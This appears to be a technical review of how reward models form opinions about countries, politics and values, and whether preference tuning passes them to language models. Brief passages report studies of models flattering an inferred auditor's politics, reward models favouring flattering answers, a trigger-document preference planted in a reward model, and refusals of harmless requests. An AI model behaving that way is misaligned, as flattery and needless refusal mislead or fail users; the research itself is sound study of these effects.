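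Bland answers cause the opposite error, making a model seem to represent a country well when it may have learned nothing about it. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that when models represented different countries' cultures, their scores clustered near the middle of almost every scale. Those scores are close to those of any country that is itself near the middle.

These weaknesses make a null result about preference tuning harder to interpret. Durmus and colleagues varied the amount of RLHF their model received and were surprised to find no strong effect on whose opinions its answers resembled. The model's opinions may not have changed, but a score averaged over many questions could also stay the same if tuning moved the model towards a country's answers on some questions and away from them on others.

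### Free answers sorted by stance

People rarely ask chatbots multiple-choice questions, so some researchers let the model write freely and classify the text afterwards. Bhatia and colleagues used 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration and abortion, and sampled five answers to each. They used GPT-4o to estimate the probabilities that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the issue, then averaged these over each topic to get a stance distribution. They subtracted the distribution before training from the one after it and called the difference drift magnitude. If support for immigration rises from 0.30 to 0.41, the drift magnitude is +0.11.

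This number shows the direction of a change in opinion, which a distance from human opinion doesn't. It also captures shifts to neutrality, which a multiple-choice survey with no neutral option can't. It depends on the classifier, but GPT-4o seems to classify the answers well. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with its labels on 92%.

When opinions are measured by sampling 250 answers per topic, chance alone can produce an error of about three percentage points if opinion is evenly divided. Reading the answer probabilities directly can detect much smaller shifts, including changes to answers so unlikely that five samples would almost never contain them.

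### Forced choices and utility functions

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, ruled out neutrality altogether. They described two states of the world, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and told the model to answer only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair in both orders, usually ten times per prompt, and fitted a utility function to the choices. In their version, called a Thurstonian model, an outcome's utility varies randomly around a mean μ with variance σ², and

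P(x chosen over y) = Φ[(μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With means of 1.0 and 0.5 and variances of 0.5, the model would choose x 69% of the time. If the fitted utilities predict choices that were left out of the fitting, the preferences are coherent. They became more so as models grew, and in the largest models less than 1% of sampled triples were circular (x over y, y over z, z over x).

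To compare countries, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of lives, N, and fitted a utility curve, U(N) = a ln N + b, for each country. The numbers of lives in two countries that have equal utility give an exchange rate. For GPT-4o, this rate was about ten American lives to one Japanese life, and the fitted utilities placed lives in Pakistan above those in China, and lives in China above those in the USA.

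A large exchange rate can come from a model whose preferences depend little on the number of lives, and need not reflect a strong preference between countries. If two countries' curves have the same slope a and differ in height by d, the exchange rate is exp(d/a). With d at 0.46, the rate is 1.6 to 1 when a is 1, and 10 to 1 when a is 0.2.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, questioned whether the preference exists when the model isn't forced to choose. They had GPT-4o compare lives in the same 11 countries. It favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no midpoint, but chose "No preference" for every pair on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint. They concluded that such answers are largely a product of the format and do not reveal stable preferences.

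Mazeika and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They noticed that models without a clear preference often choose the same letter whichever order the options appear in, which averages out to 50–50. Treating this pattern as indifference made the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices. So the differences between countries that remain after averaging depend on the countries, not on their position in the prompt. They may still be only tie-breaks, which disappear when the model can decline to choose. The answer "no preference" may itself be a learned response to any question that ranks the worth of people.

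Forcing a model to choose between options can help detect transfer, even when the model would otherwise answer "No preference". Tuning could shift the forced choice well before the model stops giving that answer, and a scale with a midpoint would miss this shift.

### How much answers depend on wording and format

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough test of survey wording. It used the Political Compass Test, which has 62 propositions and four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". When the prompt did not require a choice, all ten models often failed to make one. Zephyr, one of the models in the country comparison, never gave a valid answer. Of 100 invalid answers the researchers read, 95 included a disclaimer that the model could not have an opinion, and 63 gave arguments for both sides.

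They then forced two models to choose an answer and varied the introductory question slightly, for example from "What is your opinion" to "What is your view". Mistral 7B Instruct agreed under one wording and disagreed under another on 14 of the 62 propositions, and GPT-3.5 did so on 23. Asking for free text, such as a blog post with a clear stance, reversed the majority answer on 23 propositions for Mistral and 19 for GPT-3.5. All of these reversals went from agreement to disagreement. This pattern seems more likely to reflect a general tendency to agree in multiple choice, or to disagree in free text, than 42 separate changes of opinion.

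Khan and colleagues found similar problems in five larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 questions from GlobalOpinionsQA. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the option's text instead of its number. These trivial changes of format often moved the average answer by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

This criticism has several replies. In Röttger and colleagues' own results, both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass under every wording, and their answers to some propositions never changed. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly defends the test, citing work by David Rozado in which models leaned the same way on different political questionnaires. Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with other prompt templates and option orders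 and report that the results held. Mazeika and colleagues found high correlations between GPT-4o's utilities across seven languages, several phrasings and different option labels. Khan and colleagues themselves say that their results do not make such evaluations fundamentally invalid.

The two sides mostly measure different things. Averages over many questions are more stable than single answers, so a model can keep its broad political leaning even when a third of its individual answers change. High correlations between utilities may also come largely from easy comparisons. Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes range from receiving a kayak to an asteroid strike, and a model should rank those two correctly in any question format. Format could matter most for close comparisons, such as those between countries.

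A before-and-after comparison is less sensitive to format effects, since any effect that is the same in both models cancels out. But tuning can change the format effect itself. If tuning makes a model more likely to agree, its answers will shift on every proposition, whether or not the preference data covers it, and this will look like transfer wherever the reward model favours agreement. Researchers can guard against this by including both each proposition and its negation, and by checking that a shift appears in more than one format.

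### Correlating the change with the reward

Even a stable instrument can miss transfer if researchers compare only the final rankings. Suppose a question about countries has these log-probabilities for two answers:

| Answer | Before tuning | After tuning | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | −4 | −4.5 | −0.5 |
| Kyrgyzstan | −9 | −8 | +1 |

France is still far ahead, so the ranking has not changed, but the odds of France over Kyrgyzstan have fallen by a factor of e¹·⁵ (about 4.5), from e⁵ (148 to 1) to e³·⁵ (33 to 1). If the reward model prefers Kyrgyzstan, this shift is transfer by the definition used here, but comparing rankings would not detect it. A test of transfer should therefore correlate the log-ratios with the reward model's scores.

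The mathematics of preference tuning also supports this comparison. If reinforcement learning with a KL penalty reached its exact optimum on a prompt, the log-ratio of each answer would equal its reward divided by β, minus a constant shared by all answers to that prompt. With β at 0.1, a score gap of 0.15 would produce the shift of 1.5 in the example. This relation may not hold on a question that training didn't cover, so the slope of the shift against the score gap has to be measured. A slope of zero means no transfer, and a slope of 1/β means the opinion moved as far as it would have if training had reached the optimum on that question.

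Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, apply the relation in reverse, treating the log-ratio between any two language models as the score of an implicit reward model. They warn that raw log-ratios can be misleading for very unlikely answers, because the log-ratio between two negligible probabilities can be huge. They therefore multiply the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities, ½(p + q). In the example, this shrinks Kyrgyzstan's gain to 0.0002 and France's loss to 0.007, about 32 times as large. To validate the weighted score, they fine-tuned a small Gemma model to favour ten words associated with authority. The weighted score recovered those words better than the other measures they tried.

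The weighted score shows which changes a user might notice. The raw log-ratio measures transfer more directly, because transfer concerns odds. Junk answers are less of a risk when researchers choose the list of answers in advance.

A correlation can still mislead if tuning makes the model more or less certain in general. Tuning could have produced the changes in the table just by flattening the distribution, which moves probability from common names to rare ones. If the reward model favoured rarer names, the log-ratios would then correlate with its scores without any transfer of opinion. To test for this, researchers can adjust for each answer's probability before tuning and also check negative sentences. Flattening should raise the probability of both "Kyrgyzstan has the best flag" and "Kyrgyzstan has the worst flag", whereas a more favourable opinion should raise only the "best" sentence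 relative to other countries.

For the Starling experiment, one would compute each completed sentence's total log-probability under OpenChat 3.5 and under Starling LM, then correlate the difference (the log-ratio) with Starling RM's scores, separately for each question. The effects of a name's frequency and length largely cancel because both log-probabilities are for the same sentence. Negative questions also need no inversion. If Starling RM gives a high score to "North Korea has the worst cuisine", the test checks whether tuning made that sentence more likely.

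Ryan and colleagues ran their language models with weights rounded to 8 bits, which saves memory but adds small errors. These errors hardly matter when ranking 181 countries, but they could be larger than a slight difference between two similar models, so a test for such a difference should use full precision.

The test also needs a positive control. Starling RM can score the answers that came with Starling LM's tuning prompts, and the log-ratios for those answers should correlate with the scores. If they do not, the tuning was too weak or the measurement too noisy, and finding no correlation on the country questions would be little evidence against opinion transfer.

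## Where a reward model's opinions come from

Because a reward model starts as a language model, much of what shapes its scores is in place before it trains on any preferences. For example, Zhu and colleagues made Starling RM by replacing only the last layer of Llama 2 7B Chat, so Starling RM began training with whatever Llama 2 had learned about countries.

Most research on these opinions examines only the reward model. It shows which opinions preference tuning could pass on to a language model, but not whether the tuned model adopts them.

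### How a reward model scores unfamiliar answers

A language model converts a text into a long list of numbers, called its hidden representation, and texts with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. A reward model's score is a weighted sum of the numbers for the prompt and answer together. Preference training adjusts the weights in this sum and usually the layers that produce the representation.

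Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, worked out how training on one pair changes the score of an answer outside that pair. Write h for a representation, and a⁺ and a⁻ for the preferred and rejected answers to prompt x. If training adjusts only the weights, the score of an answer c to some other prompt z changes by

Δr(z, c) = η g × h(z, c) · [h(x, a⁺) − h(x, a⁻)]

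Here η is the learning rate, g is the probability the reward model currently gives to the wrong choice, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. The score of c rises if its representation is more closely aligned with the preferred answer's than with the rejected answer's.

Suppose a judge prefers a warm birthday message to a curt one, and subtracting the curt message's representation from the warm one's gives (1.0, 0.2). (These numbers are invented, and real representations have thousands of them.) Suppose also that two answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, "Love" and "Freedom", have the representations (0.8, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.5). Their dot products with the difference are 0.82 and 0.40, so training on the birthday messages raises the score of "Love" about twice as much as that of "Freedom", although the judge never compared the two answers. In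 another language model the same texts have different representations, so the same judgment could favour "Freedom".

The formula leaves out changes to the representations themselves, but Razin and colleagues found the behaviour it predicts in reward models with all parameters trained. In one experiment, the preferred answers expressed agreement with a statement and the rejected ones disagreement. The reward models then ranked reworded versions of these answers perfectly. When the researchers applied the same training to the implicit reward used in DPO, it ranked only about 2% of the reworded pairs correctly. A preference can therefore spread to new wording in a reward model and fail to do so in a language model trained on the same pairs. (The implicit kind did as well or better when the shift was to a new domain, such as from chat to maths.)

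### Scoring every one-word answer

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) introduced exhaustive token search in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They had a reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3 and 256,000 for Google's Gemma. Because the search scores every token instead of a sample, it is certain to find the reward model's best and worst one-token answers.

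Two reward models from the same developer scored words quite differently. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to words such as "love", "wonder" and "hope", while the one built on Llama scored "freedom" highest. The lowest scores went to slurs and words for violence in the Gemma-based model, and mostly to fragments of computer code in the Llama-based one. Both also gave very low scores to some ordinary words for minorities, such as "homosexuals". The researchers suspect that these words appear disproportionately in the unsafe or rejected answers in preference data. If so, judges who rejected abusive text taught the reward model to give low scores to words for the people abused, without expressing that opinion themselves.

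Common words also tended to score higher, and in seven of ten reward models this held even for answers to "the worst thing ever". The researchers suggested that this preference may have carried over from pretraining. Their evidence that the base model matters was weaker, because a reward model's position on the RewardBench leaderboard predicted its similarity to other reward models far better than its base model did (coefficients of 0.69 and 0.05 in a joint regression).

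In 2026, Christian and colleagues tested that influence more directly. They used ten leading reward models from RewardBench, four built on Gemma 2 and six on Llama 3. They took two kinds of words from a dictionary that psychologists had validated. Agency words concern individual goals, such as "success" and "ability", and communion words concern relationships, such as "family" and "friends". They expanded the question to 54 versions, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

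On the positive questions, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based ones ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on the negative questions, so the models weren't simply scoring certain words higher whatever the question. Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, was 0.40 to 0.43. If both groups are normally distributed, a random draw from the higher group is higher than one from the lower group about 61% of the time, so the groups overlap heavily.

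Llama-based models favor agency words only relative to Gemma-based models. Their ten highest-scoring tokens still included more communion words than agency words, with averages of 3.67 and 2.33. Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words in their top ten.

Results from a second dictionary, of moral vocabulary, were less clear. On positive questions, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care reversed on negative questions. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so they may partly reflect which words a reward model scores highly regardless of the question.

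Christian and colleagues infer from the top-ten lists that such biases would affect language models tuned with these reward models, but they did not tune any.

### Identical preference data, different base models

If the biases come from the underlying language models, those models should show them too. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B give to 82 nouns from the dictionary, and found the same split between agency and communion in the instruction-tuned and pretrained versions. Their weighted log-ratio of Llama to Gemma also favoured "Freedom" over "Love" in all 21 pairings of models from the two families, and the gap generally grew with model size.

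Public reward models can still differ in their training data and methods, so the researchers trained their own. They started from the instruction-tuned versions of the same two models and trained both with identical settings and data. One set of runs used 77,000 preference pairs from the Skywork collection, and others used between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from the Unified Feedback collection. They saved each reward model every 1,000 steps and repeated the token search.

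In the Skywork runs, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start and narrowed over the first four checkpoints. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice", and the Llama-based model raised its scores for communion words such as "families". The rankings then stabilised about a third of the way through training, with a gap remaining. The choice of dataset made little difference, but the amount of data mattered, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs to remove the gap.

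That figure does not apply to other models. In an exploratory extension, a reward model built on Qwen 2.5 3B favoured communion more strongly than the Gemma-based one. Its gap with the Llama-based model did not narrow during training and may have widened, and the gap remained with the largest amount of data. Two public reward models from other developers still differed after training on more than 630,000 preference pairs, but their training method was designed to preserve the language model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its biases.

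The training method could matter in the main experiment too. Christian and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. Training all the parameters might remove inherited preferences with less data, or at least change the figure of 100,000. Their training plots also cover only one question, about the greatest thing ever. The experiment is strong evidence that the base model affects a reward model's opinions, but it gives only a rough estimate of how much preference data would override that effect.

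An earlier experiment suggests that even chance differences in pretraining affect a reward model's scores. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of a T5 language model that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the sample of training text. They then made five reward models from each copy, again with different seeds. All 25 were about equally accurate on held-out data like the training data. But their scores diverged on answers from language models optimised for one of these reward models, and reward models from the same pretraining run agreed more than those from different runs. Two reward models from different runs disagreed about which of 16 answers was best more than half the time.

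So preference data can determine how a reward model judges familiar answers but not how it judges unfamiliar ones, which depends partly on pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that language models became closely fitted to the particular reward model used to tune them. But they measured this on the same kinds of task as the tuning, such as summarising Reddit posts, so it is not evidence about topics outside the preference data.

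### Political and demographic leanings

In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) found political opinions in reward models whose preference data had almost nothing to do with politics. They had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, on the same topic and in a similar style. Three public reward models trained on ordinary preference data gave the left-leaning statements higher average scores.

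They then trained reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones, using four datasets and three sizes of the open model Pythia. Before training, they removed the few political items they had found, about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others. The reward models still favoured left-leaning statements in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size, and larger models usually leaned further left. The lean was strong on climate and labour unions, but on taxes the reward models preferred the right-leaning statements.

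Fulay and colleagues suspected that the left lean came from style, such as more negative words in both false and right-leaning statements. They tested this with a simple model that sees only short sequences of words. It reproduced the lean on one dataset but not on the other three, and they left the source open. Pythia's hidden representations of some left-leaning statements, for instance on climate, may resemble its representations of accurate science. Rewarding accuracy would then raise the scores of those statements too. This is a conjecture, and the experiment can't separate the base model's contribution from that of the data because all 12 reward models came from Pythia. Later work by Christian and colleagues makes pretraining a more plausible source, but they did not test political statements.

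Fulay and colleagues studied only reward models, and suggested that these could account for part of the left lean that others had found in tuned language models. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, a 2026 paper, found the usual left lean in six language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But their answers moved substantially to the right when the prompt presented the person asking as a conservative Republican, about eight times as far as they moved in the other direction. Some of the measured lean may depend on who seems to be asking, so a language model and a reward model could look left-leaning for different reasons.

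Elle tested seven reward models on US survey questions. The models agreed most with people from the South with less formal education. They also agreed relatively well with people with incomes under $30,000, but poorly with some religious groups and people at the political extremes. The models ordered demographic groups fairly consistently overall (mean correlation 0.67), most consistently for income groups (0.91) and political parties (0.83), and much less so for education (0.42) and ethnicity (0.30).

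This consistency might come from similar pretraining text or preference data, but not from a single shared base model, since the seven reward models include some built on Pythia, DeBERTa and Llama 2. It might also come from the measure itself. If the answer shares that Elle computed from the scores are fairly even, they will be closest to those of groups whose members disagree among themselves. People at the political extremes probably answer more uniformly, so they would rank among the least similar groups for any reward model that produces fairly even shares.

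The result is also hard to reconcile with the left lean, because Elle and Fulay et al. both tested UltraRM and a DeBERTa-based reward model from OpenAssistant. The same reward models can apparently favour left-leaning statements and still match less-educated Southerners best on surveys. Their opinions, like those of language models, depend on how the questions are asked. Elle leaves tuning a language model with any of the seven reward models to future work.

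Other audits concern how answers are written more than what they support. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, three of which were built from different base models with the same training pipeline. The reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when a correct answer began with an expression of uncertainty. An older model favoured long answers, while several newer ones penalised them, probably because developers had overcorrected. The audit also found a bias towards answers that flatter users' views and a sensitivity to the writing styles of particular language models. Such biases could confound a test of opinions, because a reward model may prefer one side's statement only because it sounds confident.

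Preference data can shift a reward model's opinions on the topics the data cover. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned an OpenAssistant reward model on people's ratings of controversial conversations, one country at a time. Across seven countries, the model's average accuracy in predicting the ratings of other people from the same country rose from 58.6% to 62.1% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 63.4% with the paper's own method. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy most for Mexico (51.6% to 60.9%) and lowered it slightly for South Africa (64.1% to 61.8%). By contrast, Elle found that describing a demographic group in the prompt had almost no effect on a reward model's scores.

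### Agreement that comes from a common base

Tuned language models also keep traces of their base models. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* that the choice of base model and pretraining data affected the trade-offs they measured more persistently than the feedback dataset or tuning method did. A reward model and a tuned model that share a base may therefore agree on a topic outside the preference data because both inherited the same opinion.

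Suppose the reward model's scores for a set of answers correlate at 0.6 with the base model's leanings, the tuned model's leanings correlate at 0.8 with the base model's, and the reward model and tuned model have nothing else in common. The reward model's scores would then correlate at 0.48 with the tuned model's leanings, even if preference tuning had transferred nothing.

Shared base models are common. According to *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025), half of the top 30 entries on RewardBench in December 2024 used Llama 3 models. *RewardBench 2* (2025) gives two practical reasons to match the reward model to the language model. It is complicated to combine models that split text into tokens differently, and PPO brought much smaller gains when the two had different starting points, even if both were descended from Llama 3.1 and differed only in their fine-tuning.

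Zhu and colleagues made Starling by tuning a Mistral-based model with a Llama-based reward model, so the two did not share a base. If the two models had ranked countries similarly, a common base would have been an unlikely explanation.

Comparing the language model before and after tuning controls for the opinions it already had, but this is not enough when the language model and the reward model share a base model. If tuning makes the language model more confident in general, it will strengthen opinions that both models inherited from that base, and the change will look like transfer from the reward model.

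A crossed experiment can tell the two apart. Researchers would train a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model on the same preference data, then use each to tune both a Llama and a Gemma language model on the same prompts. The invented results below are the log-odds of an agency word over a communion word on uncovered questions:

| Language model | Before tuning | After tuning with the Llama-based reward model | After tuning with the Gemma-based reward model |
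|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | +1.0 | +1.5 | +1.1 |
| Gemma | −1.0 | −1.1 | −1.5 |

In the matched pairs, each language model moved 0.5 towards its reward model's view. But both language models became more extreme whichever reward model tuned them, by 0.3 on average. The effect of the reward model is the difference between the two results in each row, which is 0.4 in both rows. If tuning had only strengthened inherited opinions, that difference would be zero.

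Christian and colleagues have released the reward models from their controlled runs, which provide much of the material for this experiment. But reward models built on different base models may also differ in how much they reward length or confidence, which could indirectly affect the language model's opinions. A cleaner variant would keep one reward model and change only how it scores opinions on the uncovered topic.

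Researchers have used similar designs for other purposes. *BiasReducer* (2026) tuned a Qwen and a Llama model with either the original or a bias-corrected version of a Mistral-based reward model, so a reward model can be used to tune language models from other families. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) changed the weights inside a reward model and fine-tuned separate copies of a language model on the answers each version selected, keeping the prompts and training settings fixed.

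The effect could be small. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) gave a reward model a preference that depended on particular trigger documents, and only about 17–23% of that preference appeared in the tuned language model. If a similar fraction of the difference between Llama- and Gemma-based reward models transferred, the gap, already moderate, would shrink to less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Detecting it would take many questions and several repeated runs.

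## How a reward signal changes the model, and why unseen prompts receive no direct update

A reward model's opinion about flags, whatever its source, can affect a language model only through training updates. For the tuning prompts, one can calculate exactly how the model would answer if training ran to completion. Other prompts have no such target, and the model's answers to them change only as a side effect of updates on the tuning prompts, because all prompts share the same parameters.

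### The optimum on a tuning prompt

Take a single prompt, and write r(y) for the score of answer y and π_ref(y) for its probability under the reference model. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty looks for the probabilities π(y) that maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

The solution multiplies each reference probability by exp(r(y)/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

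π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

To show that this is the maximum, we can rearrange the solution as r(y) = β log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z and substitute that for r(y) in the first expression, which simplifies to β log Z − β KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = π*, so any other π gives a lower value.

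Suppose the reference model answers "Japan" with probability 0.6 and "Brazil" with probability 0.4, and the reward model scores "Brazil" higher by 1. At β = 0.5, the reward multiplies the odds of "Brazil" over "Japan" by e² (about 7.4), from 0.67 to 4.9, which raises the probability of "Brazil" to about 0.83. At β = 2, it multiplies the odds by only e^0.5 (about 1.65), and the probability rises to about 0.52. The penalty β therefore determines whether the same reward produces a firm preference for "Brazil" or a near tie.

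β is the weight of the penalty here, but some papers use the inverse. Christian and colleagues, for example, write the solution with exp(β·r) and give the penalty a weight of 1/β. In their notation the two results in the example would swap, with 0.83 at β = 2 and 0.52 at β = 0.5.

### Uncovered questions are absent from the objective

The formula holds separately for each prompt that training optimises. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, writes the full objective as an average over the N tuning prompts x₁ to x_N:

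J = (1/N) Σ_i [average reward of the model's answers to x_i − β × KL on x_i]

If the flag question is not among these prompts, no term in J depends on how the model answers it, so J is the same whether the model always answers "Japan" or always answers "Brazil". If a language model stored its answers in a table with a separate row for each prompt, tuning would not change the row for the flag question.

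The KL penalty doesn't directly protect the model's opinion about flags either. It compares the tuned model with the reference model only on the tuning prompts, so that opinion could change without increasing the penalty. A larger β may still help indirectly by keeping the parameters closer to where they started. Experiments that vary β and measure opinions on value-laden topics can test this.

The formula predicts implausibly large changes when applied to questions that tuning didn't cover. With scores of 2.0 for Japan and 0.5 for Brazil and β at 0.1, tuning should multiply the odds of Japan over Brazil by e¹⁵, or more than three million. Ryan and colleagues found no such shift in Starling LM, whose ranking of countries stayed close to those of related models.

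Suppose two reward models give identical scores to every answer the language model writes during tuning, but rank the world's flags in opposite orders. Tuning with either one would produce the same model, given the same random seed, because their scores for flags never enter an update. This holds for any network and any amount of training.

It also limits what some experiments can show. A researcher might change only a reward model's scores on the uncovered topic and check whether the tuned model's opinion changes with them. If no sampled answer touches on the topic, the changed scores can't affect the opinion. A positive result would therefore mean that some sampled answers did touch on it.

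So when a tuned model moves towards the reward model's view of a topic that training did not cover, that view did not cause the change. The most likely explanation is that both models were affected by a common cause. For example, a preference about covered topics may have spread to the uncovered one in both models.

### How training on one prompt changes the answers to another

A language model uses shared parameters to answer different prompts, so an update for one prompt usually changes the answers to others. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, analyse these side effects step by step for instruction tuning and preference tuning. They suggest that these effects may explain some false answers, in which a model answers one question with phrases or facts it learned for another.

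The analysis relies on gradients. The gradient of an answer's log-probability lists, for every parameter, how fast the log-probability would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, derives the effect of one update in two steps:

1. After a small change in the parameters, an answer's log-probability changes by approximately the dot product of its gradient and the parameter change.
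2. The parameter change is itself a multiple of the training example's gradient.

Together, these give a dot product of two gradients, one for the observed answer and one for the training example. It is positive if a small step along one gradient makes both answers more likely, negative if the step makes one more likely and the other less likely, and zero if the step has no first-order effect on the other answer.

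Tomihari extends this to reinforcement learning. The result is for single tokens, but it has the same form for a whole answer c to an uncovered prompt z:

Δ log π(c | z) ≈ (η/N) Σ_i average over y of [r̂(x_i, y) × g(z, c) · g(x_i, y)]

Here g is the gradient of an answer's log-probability, η is the learning rate and r̂ is the reward minus the penalty. The average is over answers y that the model writes to the tuning prompt x_i. The formula contains the rewards of these answers but not the reward of c, so the reward model's ranking of flags makes no difference.

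Suppose the only tuning prompt asks for a cover letter, and the model is equally likely to write a formal letter or a chatty one. The reward model scores the formal letter 1 and the chatty one 0. Because the two probabilities must add up to 1, anything that makes one letter likelier makes the other less likely, and their gradients are exact opposites. Suppose "Japan", as an answer to the flag question, has a dot product of 0.2 with the formal letter and therefore −0.2 with the chatty one, while "Brazil" has −0.1 and 0.1. With a learning rate of 0.01, and ignoring the penalty, one update changes the log-probability of "Japan" by 0.01 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.001 and that of "Brazil" by −0.0005. The log-odds of Japan over Brazil rise by 0.0015. (All these numbers are invented.)

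A shift of 0.0015 in the log-odds is negligible for one update, but tuning involves many updates. If 1,000 updates on different prompts all produced this shift in the same direction, the total would be 1.5, which multiplies the odds by about 4.5. If each update were equally likely to favour either country, most of the shifts would cancel, and the total would typically be about 0.05, a change of 5% in the odds. An opinion on an uncovered topic can therefore change a great deal, but only if many tuning prompts happen to shift it in the same direction.

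The change might agree with the reward model if the two models share a base. In Razin and colleagues' formula for reward models, how much training on one pair changes the score of an unrelated answer also depends on similarities between texts, and models with a common base may represent the same texts as similar. A judge's preference for formal letters could then raise the reward model's score for "Japan", and tuning on formal letters could raise the language model's probability of "Japan" for the same reason. The language model would appear to have adopted the reward model's view of flags, although the two had only generalised alike. This is speculative, but it suggests that transfer to uncovered topics is more likely between models with a common base than between Starling RM and Starling LM, which came from Llama and Mistral.

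### Similar gradients do not require similar topics

Tomihari's measurements of the hidden representations just before the final layer suggest that prompts can have similar gradients even when their topics are unrelated. In Pythia 2.8B, the representations of different samples had an average cosine similarity of 0.61, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, and no pair fell below 0.25. The average for Qwen 2.5 3B was 0.66, although some pairs were close to 0.

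Tomihari splits the similarity between gradients into one part that depends on the representations and another that depends on how the earlier layers produce them. When the representations overlap this much, the first part of a rewarded update raises the sampled token's score more than any other token's, whatever the prompt. So if answers about holidays often mention Japan and earn high rewards, this part of the update also makes "Japan" more likely as an answer to the flag question.

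But it also makes "Japan" more likely as the country with the worst flag. A real change in opinion has to come from the second part of the similarity, which can distinguish between contexts.

Tomihari also looked at which tokens' final-layer weights changed most when Pythia was tuned with GRPO. The top five were "bringing", "Several", "it", "Conduct" and "biomark". None of these looks like an opinion, but the list comes from a single setup, and a shift in opinion could be spread over small changes to many tokens' weights.

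In principle, researchers could use the formula to predict which tuning data will change a given opinion. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), a paper about models that process images as well as text, proves that one training step on example A changes the log-probability of example B as much as one step on B changes that of A. Researchers could therefore take a single training step towards "Japan" on the flag question and see which of the tuning answers become more likely. Rewarding those answers should make "Japan" more likely.

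The full calculation takes a lot of computation for long answers. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which uses the same mathematics to study why models refuse harmless requests, simplifies it by considering only the first token of each answer. That would work well for one-word answers about countries but poorly for essays on immigration, because an essay's first words reveal little about its stance.

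### Where the first-order account breaks down

The formula describes one small step and leaves out a remainder that grows with the square of the step size. Tomihari considers this remainder negligible because preference tuning uses low learning rates and often caps the size of gradients. The formula also assumes plain gradient ascent, whereas most training uses optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the step for each parameter and so change which examples affect one another.

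A larger problem is that the similarities change as the model learns. They stay fixed only in an idealised, infinitely wide network, and Ren acknowledges that this theory does not capture how real networks develop new internal features. The cover-letter example multiplies the first step's effect by 1,000, so its result is a rough guess.

Evidence is mixed on whether one example's influence on others stays stable during training. According to *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better*, Ren and Sutherland found that relative influence stayed roughly stable while they fine-tuned language models. But Lee, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, predicted that influence can peak sharply or change sign when a network enters a new stage of learning, and confirmed this in a toy model. Preference tuning is short and starts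 from a capable model, so it seems closer to the first case. A long reinforcement learning run that teaches new skills might be closer to the second.

The account is most useful for explaining why a model's opinion on a topic can change without any training on that topic. We can't use it to predict whether tuning on Python exercises will make a model more favorable toward Japan's flag unless we measure the gradients.

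### Reinforcement learning needs answers that differ

Even on covered questions, a reward can change an opinion only if the language model sometimes expresses a different one. In the cover letter example, the update depends on the difference between the two scores. If the model wrote only formal letters, there would be no other kind to compare them with. More generally, when a model chooses between two answers with probabilities p and 1 − p, the expected push from the reward is proportional to p(1 − p). This product is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 99%, so the push is about 25 times weaker when the model already gives one answer almost every time. Tomihari cites work by Noam Razin and others, who found that a language model's gradients can similarly vanish when the rewards of its answers hardly vary.

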